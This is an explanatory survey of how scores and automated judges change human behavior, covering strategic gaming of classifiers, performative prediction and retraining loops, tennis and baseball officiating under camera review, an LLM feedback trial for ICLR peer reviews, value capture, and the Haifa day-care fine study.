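Suppose a hiring program accepts applicants who score at least 80, acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 0.2. Applicants who start between 70 and 80 will pay to reach the cutoff. The employer can anticipate this and raise the cutoff to 90. Now only applicants who started above 80 will find it worthwhile to reach 90, so the program again accepts almost exactly the people the employer wanted. But those who started between 80 and 90 have to spend up to 2 on a result they already deserved.

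Hardt and colleagues prove that when the costs of gaming have a simple structure, as with the price of additional books, an efficient algorithm can come as close as desired to the best accuracy possible under gaming. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong. They don't recommend relying on secrecy, because the details of a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer them from its decisions.

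The model predicts that people just below a cutoff will change the most, while those safely above it will have little reason to. This fits the Uber and Lyft drivers who stopped caring about their rating once it was safely high. But when a bonus depends on a percentage score, even the best agents have a reason to adjust, because each additional point can earn them more money.

The main limitation is that Jury aims to classify people by the features they had before they responded, so every change counts as a distortion. The model treats an applicant who takes a course and becomes better at the job the same as one who lists a course they never took.

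### When a score can reward real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) separate these cases in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* They imagine a teacher who sees a test score and a homework score for each student. Students can study, which improves both scores. They can also cheat on the test or copy their homework from the internet, but each of these improves only one score. The teacher wants them to study but can't see how they spend their time.

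Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score. Cheating is then the fastest way to raise the test score, and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework score. Yet if the two scores count equally, students do best by studying, because an hour of it adds 4 points in total. At these constant rates, studying is still best as long as the test makes up between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 90 percent, an hour of cheating adds 2.7 points to the weighted grade, compared with 2 for studying.

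In this example, a student needs 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying, to match the scores from one hour of studying. But if that hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying would match it, and the student could spend the remaining 20 minutes raising the scores further. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then persuade a student who cared only about the grade to study.

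Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. An evaluator can induce a particular kind of effort unless some mix of other actions would earn people scores at least as high with less effort. They also prove that if any scheme that rewards higher scores can induce that kind of effort, so can a simple weighted sum. For an employer, this means that if people can satisfy a rubric with less effort by other means, combining the same answers in a more elaborate formula won't fix it, and the employer has to observe something new.

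The telephone company could, for example, also count how many customers call back within a week about the same problem. Solving the problem reduces repeat calls and probably makes the conversation go better, so it improves both measures, whereas reciting a sympathetic sentence improves only one. This advantage would shrink if agents found an easy way to prevent repeat calls, such as sending everyone to the website. Amazon's pickers found a similar shortcut when they learned to log out and wait for a better route.

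When a score has a cutoff, whether people game it or improve depends partly on how far they are from the cutoff. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between improvement, which takes more effort but works reliably, and manipulation, which takes less effort but might fail. In the model, people close to the cutoff always choose manipulation. Those farther away choose improvement if the effort is low enough, but when improvement takes a great deal of effort, everyone who responds at all chooses manipulation. Moving the cutoff changes which people do what, but the overall pattern depends on how much effort the two actions take and how well they work. An employer that wants better work may therefore achieve more by making training easier than by adjusting the pass mark.

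Repeated scoring can also favor real improvement, because a skill continues to pay off in later evaluations. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a condition under which people will never choose to improve, however the evaluator designs the levels:

(1 − d × k) × cost of improving > cost of gaming

Here d is how much a person values future results and k is how much of the improvement lasts, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose improving costs 3 and gaming costs 2. In a single evaluation, nobody would improve. If d and k are both 0.8, the effective cost of improving falls to 1.08, and a well-designed system can encourage it. For an agent who expects to quit soon, with a d of 0.2 and the same k, the effective cost is 2.52, again more than the cost of gaming. By this reasoning, a call center with high staff turnover should expect more gaming than one where people stay for years,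 even if both use the same software.

### Retraining on the behavior a model caused

The discussion so far has assumed that the scoring rule stays fixed while people respond to it. In practice, developers also update their models with new data, which may already reflect people's responses to the old model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a mathematical framework for this loop. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

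In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those parameters, and Z is a single case drawn from it. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about that case. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

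A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all possible models. Finding one requires anticipating how people would respond to models that nobody has used yet. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest average loss on the data it produced, so a developer who retrains it on those data gets the same model again. A model can have either property without the other.

A biased-coin example in the paper translates easily to a workplace. A company predicts whether newly hired agents will pass their probation. In the past, 70 percent of referred hires passed, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Managers now give more help to people with high predictions. As a result, the actual pass rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points a prediction is above 50 percent, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below. The original model predicts 70 percent for the referred group, and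 74 percent of them pass. The company retrains the model, which now predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent pass. With further retraining, both the predictions and the pass rates settle at 75 percent for the referred group and 25 percent for everyone else.

The predictions are now exactly right and the model is stable, but the predictions have also widened the gap between the groups from 40 points to 50. A stable model accurately predicts the behavior it caused, whether or not that behavior is good. Likewise, if all agents in the script example settled on the 7–1 split, a model that predicted this split would be perfectly accurate and stable, but every call would be worth 2.65 instead of 4.

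The performatively optimal model is optimal only in its prediction error, so it isn't necessarily better for the people it scores. In the probation example, with squared error as the loss, the optimal model predicts a pass rate of about 83 percent for the referred group, but about 77 percent pass. Its predictions are too extreme, but they widen the gap between the groups, which makes each person's result easier to predict. An employer who cares about fairness or the quality of the work has to include it in the loss or judge it separately.

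Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of data moves by at most ε times that distance.
- γ (gamma) measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A larger γ means that the data determine the best parameters more firmly.
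- β (beta) limits how quickly the slope of the loss, which training follows, can change when the data or the parameters change.

Retraining settles when people's responses are weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the probation example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2.

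If the condition doesn't hold, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a model predicts at least a 50 percent chance of a jam, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the model predicts 100 percent, the road empties. The retrained model then predicts 0 percent, the road fills again, and the predictions alternate forever. A scoring system could behave similarly if agents dropped a phrase whenever it stopped earning points and returned to it whenever it earned them again.

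Convergence can also lead to a bad result. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining reliably finds the only stable model, which has the highest performative risk of all. This happens when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so the condition for convergence still holds. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether they make sense elsewhere. The case is artificial, but it shows that a developer cannot treat the end of visible change as evidence of quality.

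Later work deals with stronger influence. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability guarantees beyond the original condition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) addresses a practical problem with such results: a developer might have to deploy a very large number of models before reaching a stable mixture of them. In a workplace, each deployment would again change the standard people work to.

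Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a reason why stable points should exist. Hardt assumes that at least a small part of what the model predicts, such as the intrinsic quality of an item, does not depend on the model, and analyzes retraining as a search for that part. In a call center, a corrected bill might be such a signal, since the bill is right or wrong whatever the rubric rewards. How far this applies is uncertain, because companies rarely know how strongly their models influence people. The mathematics shows what would make a loop settle, but predicting whether a particular call center's loop will settle would require measuring ε.

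### Mistaken beliefs and changed values

Most of these models assume that people understand the score and respond to it optimally. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the Contestant knows the rule, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave behavioral biases to future work. Researchers have started to relax this assumption. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), for instance, aims to make strategic classification more realistic about behavior.

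Many scored workers, including the freelancers and call-center staff in the previous section, are guessing at what the software rewards. An agent who wrongly believes that sympathy counts for most of her score may spend seven units on it and one on the problem. The call gets worse and her score doesn't improve. To predict what these workers will do, a researcher needs to know what they believe about the score as well as how it works.

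Performative prediction can account for some mistakes people make, because D(θ) can describe any response to a model, sensible or not. But it assumes that the same model always produces the same data. A rumor about what the software rewards could break this assumption by changing how a whole office talks to customers while the model stays the same.

A score may also change what people value. In the models of incentives and gaming, people's goals stay fixed and the score changes only which actions are rewarded. When the bonus for following the script ends, Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker has no further reason to favor the script and will return to an even split if the employer asks for one. A real call-center agent may by then believe that a well-scripted call is a good call, and so may keep favoring the script. Management researchers use the term surrogation for a related effect, in which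 managers begin to treat a measure as though it were the goal it stands for.

If agents have internalized the script in this way, a company cannot restore last year's behavior by bringing back last year's rubric. The models can therefore explain why a score changes behavior, but they do not account for norm drift.

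## Does correction by a machine make people better, or only closer to the machine?

Sports officials are easier to study than call-center agents, whose scores may rise because they do better work or because they game the scoring. In professional tennis and baseball, cameras record where the ball went, so researchers can check officials' decisions against the ball's location, including decisions nobody disputed.

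An official's close calls can change in two ways. The official may move the point at which they switch from one call to the other, for example by calling more doubtful balls in. Or they may get better at telling apart balls that land just on either side of the line. Psychologists call the first a change in criterion and the second an increase in sensitivity. Greater sensitivity reduces every kind of mistake. Moving the criterion reduces one kind and increases another, so it lowers the total only if the old criterion was badly placed.

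### Line calls in tennis

In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras, reconstructs the ball's path, and a stadium screen shows where it landed. If the official was wrong, the whole crowd sees the correction. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only when the official was right.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) measures tennis officials' mistakes with and without Hawk-Eye review. This was possible because Hawk-Eye recorded ball locations at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. The study covers 698 men's singles matches, 109 without review and 589 with it, and uses records of challenges to recover the original call wherever Hawk-Eye had reversed it.

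Under review, officials called more of the closest balls in. Before review, they wrongly called in about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, which is less than a third of a ball's width. Under review, that share rose by 8.6 percentage points, and the share of balls up to 20 mm inside the line that they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points.

A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call is harder for officials to correct than a wrong "in" call. After a wrong "in" call, the players keep playing, and if a challenge shows that the ball was out, the challenger normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally. If a challenge shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned it, and then either awards the point or orders a replay. Cameras can't settle that question, and the players may dispute the umpire's answer.

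Officials don't seem to have simply avoided the mistakes that players were most likely to expose. For balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8 percent of wrong "in" calls but only 21.6 percent of wrong "out" calls, so an official who just wanted fewer reversals had reason to call more balls out. After a reversal, officials' close calls later in the match also shifted away from the mistake they had just made, and the shift was larger when the mistake had been a wrong "out" call.

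The table shows what happened to mistakes overall, before any adjustment for differences between matches.

| Per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" calls by officials | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Wrong "out" calls by officials | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| All wrong calls by officials | 13.89 | 12.46 |
| Wrong calls remaining after challenges | 13.89 | 9.02 |

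Most of the improvement for players came from the corrections themselves. After adjustments, the officials' own error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. There was no sign that they had become careless because the cameras would catch their mistakes. Their error rate fell by 2.3 points on shots other than serves, although the evidence for this is fairly weak, but rose by 7.3 points on serves that landed within 20 mm of the line.

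Whether the officials' new habits were an improvement depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Almog and colleagues estimated the technology's value twice, first assuming that officials would call as before and then using the calls they actually made under review. If both mistakes are equally harmful and correcting them costs nothing, the second estimate justifies spending about 32 percent more on the system than the first. But if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, the change in officials' calls makes the system worth less than the first estimate. Such a ratio seems unlikely in tennis but more plausible in medical screening, where a missed disease and a false alarm can have very different consequences.

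Tournaments did not adopt review at random, so the comparison was not an experiment. When the researchers looked only at events they could observe both with and without review, the shift toward "in" was smaller and no longer statistically clear. A leading official from the period told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, which makes instructions a less likely explanation for the shift.

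### How baseball umpires changed

In baseball, the umpire behind home plate judges each pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The umpire calls a strike if the pitch passes through the strike zone, an invisible area above the plate, and a ball if it doesn't. Three strikes put the batter out, while four balls let him walk to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting the pitcher, catcher or batter challenge these calls, with a camera system making the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

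Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analyzed 4,114,256 of these calls from 2015 to August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. Players won 53.6 percent of the challenges. To separate the umpires' criterion from their sensitivity, the researchers fitted a curve for each edge of the zone. Leaving out adjustments for the game situation and other factors, it is:

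P(strike call) = 1 / (1 + e^−((d + α) / σ))

Here d is the pitch's distance in inches from the edge of a fixed reference zone, positive inside the zone. α (alpha) is how far the umpire's own boundary lies outside that edge. σ (sigma) describes the width of the region in which the umpire might call similar pitches either way, so a smaller σ means more consistent calls. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical umpires.

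| Umpire | Chance of a strike call half an inch outside the edge | Chance of a strike call half an inch inside the edge |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, σ = 1 | 50% | 73% |
| α = 0, σ = 1 | 38% | 62% |
| α = 0, σ = 0.5 | 27% | 73% |

An umpire who lowers α from 0.5 to 0 calls fewer strikes on pitches outside the edge but misses more strikes inside it. An umpire who then halves σ makes fewer mistakes on both sides of the edge.

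At every edge except the top, the umpires' boundary moved inward in 2026, toward the automated zone, by more than the trend from 2015 to 2025 predicted. Their consistency did not jump in the same way. It was better than the average of earlier seasons, as measured by a lower σ, but only by about as much as the existing trend would suggest.

The umpires' mistakes fit this pattern. Among ordinary fastballs within three inches of an edge, they wrongly called strikes on 25.0 percent of pitches outside the zone, down from an average of 41.9 percent. The share of pitches inside the zone that they wrongly called balls hardly changed, from 15.3 to 15.4 percent. For changeups, a slower pitch, that share rose from 13.3 to 18.1 percent.

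Umpires also reacted to individual corrections. When a challenge turned a ball into a strike, the umpire's strike zone expanded at that edge for the rest of the game. When a challenge turned a strike into a ball, the zone seemed to shrink there, although this result was less certain. Lee and colleagues detected neither change at the start of the umpire's next game.

These results can't prove that the challenge system caused the larger shift in 2026. Every umpire started working under it at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and MLB introduced a new definition of the strike zone along with it.

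### A strike zone designed by the league

In these figures, a "mistake" is a call that disagrees with the automated zone of 2026, even if the pitch was thrown in 2015. Lee and colleagues needed one fixed reference for all twelve seasons, and they don't claim that umpires should have used it throughout. The automated zone also differs from the rulebook zone. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces how MLB arrived at it over seven years of testing. The researchers interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans, and attended games and umpire training camps.

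| | Rulebook zone | Automated zone |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the pants, in the batting stance | 53.5% of standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | A solid block above home plate | A flat rectangle above the middle of home plate |

MLB tried setting the strike zone by the batter's stance but found the tracking data too unreliable, partly because the system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder, so it used standing height instead. The league monitored strikeouts and walks when choosing the percentages of height, because it believed fans wanted more action. In minor-league tests, the top of the zone was at 56 percent of height in 2021 and 51 percent in 2022. This lowered the top by 3.6 inches for a six-foot batter, more than the width of a baseball, so a high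 pitch that was a strike in 2021 could have been a ball in 2022.

The flat shape came from a problem with curveballs. A curveball can clip the front of the rulebook's solid zone and then drop below it before reaching the catcher. Under the written rule this is a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. When the league first tested a solid zone in 2019, players complained about these pitches. MLB switched to a flat zone at the front of the plate, then moved it to the middle after umpires warned that players would not accept some of the calls.

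Conforming to the machine can therefore conflict with being accurate. That curveball is a strike under the rulebook, so an umpire who learns to call it a ball, as the machine does, follows the rulebook less closely. MLB also based the automated zone partly on umpires' habits, and umpires have since moved their own boundary closer to it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that it makes more sense to treat such a system as the rule than as an approximation of it. This is persuasive for baseball, where the league has the authority to define a strike and both teams can play under the same definition. It is less persuasive for a telephone company, because redefining a good call doesn't correct a customer's bill.

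### Favoritism

Some umpiring faults do not depend on where the edge of the strike zone should be. If an umpire calls pitches in the same place differently for two batters, at least one of them has reason to complain, however the zone is defined.

Before 2026, umpires tended to favor well-known batters by giving them a smaller strike zone. Lee and colleagues measured status by how often a player had been selected for the All-Star Game, an annual match between leading players. In 2026, the difference between high-status and low-status batters narrowed. Well-known pitchers had benefited from a larger zone, but the evidence that their advantage shrank was weaker.

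Umpires have also long called a larger strike zone when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and a smaller one when the batter has no balls and two strikes. They still did so in 2026, although the zone shrank in both situations. Their zone was already small with two strikes, so the general shrinkage could take them further from the machine's standard.

Camera monitoring may also have reduced racial bias two decades earlier. By 2003, MLB had installed a system called QuesTec in 11 of its 30 ballparks. It graded umpires' calls afterward but did not overturn them. If more than 10 percent of an umpire's calls differed from QuesTec's records, the league reviewed the umpire's work. A poor evaluation could affect promotion, assignment to important games or continued employment. This resembles the scoring of call-center agents more closely than the challenge system does. The pitcher Tom Glavine,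 who relied on pitches near the edges, complained that umpires in his home park no longer called those pitches strikes because they "don't want the machine to give them poor grades".

Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2007) examined calls from the 2004 to 2006 seasons in *Strike Three*. In parks without QuesTec, a pitch was 0.63 percentage points more likely to be a called strike when the umpire and pitcher shared a race or ethnicity. They found no such advantage in parks with QuesTec. Umpires rotated around the league, so the same people worked in both kinds of park. The advantage also disappeared at well-attended games, which suggests that scrutiny of any kind may have been enough to remove it.

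Other economists have disputed this finding. In *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012) used data from a longer period, 1997 to 2008, and found little evidence of racial bias once they accounted for differences between individual pitchers and umpires. They traced much of the disagreement to one modeling choice. The apparent effect of QuesTec was statistically significant if the model gave each pitcher separate baselines for parks with and without the cameras, but not if each pitcher had a single baseline. In the published version (2015), they again concluded that the evidence for bias depends on the method. The cameras may have reduced racial bias, but these studies don't establish that they did.

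It is also uncertain how much the league needed the cameras to change umpires' behavior. Research on QuesTec that Lee and colleagues review found some reduction in shirking, but it emphasized how readily umpires followed the league's directives, even where QuesTec was not monitoring them. An employer that sees behavior change after installing a scoring system should therefore ask whether it also gave people clearer instructions, which might have produced part of the change on their own.

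### When the machine makes every call

South Korea's top baseball league went further in 2024. Its automated system judges every pitch and sends the result to the umpire's earpiece, and nobody can challenge the call. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, studied more than a million pitches from 2021 to 2026. Calls matched their reconstruction of the automated rule 91.6 percent of the time in 2023 and 98.6 percent in 2024. The calls became more uniform because umpires were repeating the machine's decisions, not because they had learned to judge pitches better.

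Full automation in Korea removed umpiring habits that persisted under the American challenge system. On pitches near the edge of the zone, Korean umpires had been 6.1 percentage points more likely to call a strike when the batter was well ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less likely when the batter had two strikes. Automation eliminated both differences. It also eliminated most of the advantage of star batters, who had been 1.5 points less likely than others to receive a strike call on the same pitch.

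The machine also made framing worthless, the skill of catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Some Korean catchers had been consistently better at framing than others, but under automation the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. Whether this is a loss depends on what one values in baseball, since framing works by misleading the umpire but many players and fans regard it as an art. In a 2024 MLB survey that Wang and colleagues report, 8 percent of players and coaches wanted full automation, while 54 percent preferred a challenge system.

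Removing the umpires' preferences led to more strikes against tall batters on high pitches. Human umpires had put the top of the strike zone at nearly the same height above the ground for everyone, about 102 cm for the shortest batters and 105 cm for the tallest. The automated zone depends on the batter's height, and its top is at about 110 cm for the tallest group. The effect on the results of tall batters' turns at bat was close to zero, however, because few pitches fall where the two standards differ.

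Pitchers responded quickly, throwing 34.6 percent of their pitches in the upper third of the zone or above it in 2024, up from 30.2 percent in 2023. Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, since right-handed pitchers were already throwing higher. Left-handed pitchers had not been, but they caught up within a season. Cho and Lee found no evidence that batters changed when they swung. They suggest that a pitcher can plan in advance and use the same plan against every batter, whereas a batter has a fraction of a second to decide and gains little by adjusting. If this is right, people will adapt to an automated standard most readily when they can benefit repeatedly from one change in routine. A call-center agent, for example, can use the same stock phrase from a script with every customer.

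### Feedback on peer reviews

When a camera overturns a call, the umpire learns that one decision was wrong but gets no advice on how to make better ones. Some AI systems are designed to give such advice. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested one at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). Papers submitted to such conferences are reviewed by other researchers, and authors often complain that the reviews are vague or careless.

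The system read each paper and review, then suggested changes to vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two language models drafted suggestions, a third combined them, a fourth removed those that were wrong or petty, and a fifth put them in a standard format. If the result passed four automated tests, the reviewer received it about an hour after submitting the review. All five models were a version of Claude from 2024, so a system built today might give better advice.

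Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which only they and the conference chairs could see and which didn't affect which papers were accepted. The trial therefore tested advice rather than scoring. Reviewers had no grade or bonus at stake, so the results can't show what would happen if the conference ranked them by how well they met the system's criteria.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4 percent of the control group. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first leaves out 3,521 selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because they needed none. But even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4 percent, so the feedback clearly led people to revise.

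It is harder to establish how much better the reviews became. Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. This is encouraging because the judges were people, not the system that gave the advice. But all 100 cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions they received, so the result is weak evidence about those who used one suggestion or none. Most reviewers who received feedback did not revise at all. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length can bias people who judge review quality, so some of the preference may have been for longer reviews.

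The paper's examples show how much revisions can differ. In one, a reviewer had objected that several theorems depended on a strong assumption, and the system asked why this was a problem for the paper under review. The reviewer responded by discussing two earlier works that went beyond the assumption and asking the authors to explain what made it hard to do the same. None of this was in the feedback, so the reviewer was using their own knowledge to improve the criticism.

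Another reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on classifying images. The system suggested asking how the method could be adapted to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise, and it gave two sample questions. The reviewer copied both into the review word for word. This probably helped the authors, who now had something specific to answer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer got better at writing useful questions. If many reviewers did the same, their reviews could start to sound alike.

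Authors' replies to reviews in the feedback group were 6 percent longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5 percent longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, although longer reviews may have given authors more to answer. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

### What would count as improvement

The tennis study can detect improvement because the line exists independently of the machine. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm, so it may misjudge a ball that lands within a few millimeters of the line, but it is precise enough to judge most calls in the 20 mm bands. The researchers still needed to count both wrong "out" calls and wrong "in" calls, because counting only wrong "out" calls would have made the officials appear to improve much more than they did.

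In baseball, closer agreement with the automated zone isn't enough to show that umpires have improved, because MLB could change the zone next season. Consistency is a better test, since an umpire with a low σ could apply any zone more reliably after learning its edges. Less favoritism is also an improvement under any zone that treats players alike. In 2026, umpires were fairer to less famous batters but no more consistent than earlier progress would have predicted. A call center could similarly check whether agents give equally good help to customers who have the same problem but different accents, without first agreeing on every detail of a good call.

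In peer review, a stronger test would use a random sample of reviews from both groups, including those that nobody revised. Experts who did not know which group a review came from could judge whether its criticisms were both correct and clear. This would measure the effect on the reviews, but researchers would need to examine later reviews, written without help, to find out whether the reviewers themselves had improved.

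The ICLR trial was not set up for that purpose. It assigned feedback to individual reviews, so someone who reviewed several papers could have received feedback on one review and none on another. If that person applied what they learned to all their reviews, the control reviews would have improved too, and the trial would have underestimated the benefit. Assigning feedback by reviewer would avoid this problem. An employer could do the same with its agents if it judged their later work by something other than the score they had been coached to raise.

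## Do people keep the machine's standard when the scoring stops?

If the telephone company stops scoring its calls, an agent who followed the script only for the bonus should soon drop it, while one who has internalized it should keep using it. Removing the score is therefore the basic test for telling compliance from internalization. Researchers then watch what the agents do and find out which calls the agents consider good.

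| After the scoring ends | She considers a scripted call good | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the script | Internalization | Habit, caution or pressure from colleagues |
| She drops the script | A standard she can't act on, perhaps because of a new time limit | Compliance that ended with the score |

A call-center agent may keep to the script after scoring stops because she suspects the company is still listening. A convincing test would therefore need agents who believe the scoring has ended and a comparison group whose calls the company still scores. It would also need checks over several months, because some adjustments fade quickly, as baseball umpires' reactions to overturned calls did.

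### Value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives a philosophical account of how a score can become a value. It begins with a relative's vacation in Europe. Her friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and they skipped the opera because it involved too little walking. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens in three steps:

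1. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or that are still taking shape.
2. The person enters a setting, often an institution, that supplies an explicit and usually simplified version of one of those values.
3. The person takes over this version without adapting it, and it becomes their main source of reasons in that part of life.

The third step excludes much ordinary learning. Nguyen learned to love jazz with a friend's guidance but then developed a personal taste in it, which is not value capture. Someone can use a step count as a rough guide to health without being captured, if they sometimes ask whether it is making them feel better and are prepared to drop it.

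In some cases people change how they describe their values, like someone who entered a career for joy and now cares only about money. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as before but apply them using the metric. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth and understanding, yet judge every article by its citations. This complicates the removal test, because an agent might say that good service means solving the customer's problem, then rate her own calls by how many rubric items she covered. Researchers would learn more by asking her to judge particular calls, including one in which an agent ignores the script and fixes the bill.

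Nguyen offers several reasons why people adopt metrics as values. People tend to trust information that is easy to process, and numbers are familiar. Clear goals are also pleasant, as in games, where players always know what they should be doing and how well they have done. And when everyone uses the same metric, people can justify themselves to others more easily.

People may come to value a ranking even without a financial reward. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very invested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. But officials may have wanted the prestige of a high rank, so this case doesn't prove that they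 came to value the ranking for itself.

Nguyen argues that the harm is a poor fit between the value and the person. Large institutions need measures that people in many places can apply the same way and add up. Nguyen illustrates this with the historian Theodore Porter's account of land measurement in England. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could judge its size. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant administrator, but it doesn't measure how many people the land can feed.

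People can adjust their own values in response to experience. As a rock climber, Nguyen was miserable while trying to advance on the standard difficulty scale, but began to flourish after switching to elegant climbs and trying to move with control. Someone who adopts an institution's metric unchanged gives up this adjustment. Consent does not solve the problem, because the person can only accept or reject the metric as a whole, as with a software license agreement.

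AI evaluators could weaken this objection. A language model can assess qualities that a step counter cannot, and a company could write a separate rubric for bereaved callers. But call-center agents rarely get to revise the rubric, and a company that wants to compare hundreds of them still has a reason to score them all on one scale.

Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score* also deals with value capture. tjwilson's blog post *Dude, Value Capture* discusses the book and gives the example of a philosophy degree, where the credential does not quite represent what the degree means.

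### Law schools under a ranking

Nguyen's main case comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a book by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder about the magazine US News & World Report's rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on academic research or corporate law, and others on serving poor local communities. Applicants had to find out each school's mission, which led many to consider what they wanted from a legal career.

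The ranking depended mostly on incoming students' grades and admission test scores and on graduates' employment rate. A school that focused on something else fell in the ranking, and then lost donations and applicants. According to Espeland and Sauder, most schools abandoned their original missions and reorganized admissions and teaching around the formula.

Nguyen does not count all of this as value capture. Administrators may have kept their old values and given in to perverse incentives, since defying the ranking could ruin the school. Applicants are the clearer case, because Espeland and Sauder found in their online discussions that most seemed to care about the ranking directly and assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list.

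Applicants' discussions of the ranking suggest that they have internalized it, but can't fully rule out that they are only complying with it. Employers also care about a school's rank, so an applicant with no personal attachment to the list might discuss it just as eagerly. Removing the ranking would help distinguish the two, because administrators who had only been complying would have a reason to revive their old missions, while applicants who had internalized the ranking would look for another list.

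### A fine for late parents

A payment or penalty may also have a lasting effect by displacing another motive, such as consideration for others. Economists call this crowding out. The standard example comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centers closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with the children when parents were late.

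For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers, where parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centers canceled the fine without explanation.

| Late pickups per center per week | Before (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
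|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. It was already about 18.5 in the last eight weeks of the fine, so it didn't really jump again at the end. The average for weeks 5 to 16 is lower because it includes a period when parents were still adjusting.

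Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations. One is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and had feared something serious, such as the center excluding their child. Parents inferred from the small fine that nothing worse was coming, and they still believed this after the fine ended. The other explanation involves a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. They went on seeing it as a service when the price fell to zero. The researchers could not rule out either explanation with their data.

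The day-care study therefore shows why we can't tell from behavior alone whether people's values have changed. The parents may have learned only how lenient the center was, without changing their idea of considerate conduct. To find out, researchers would have had to ask them what they thought of a parent who arrives late.

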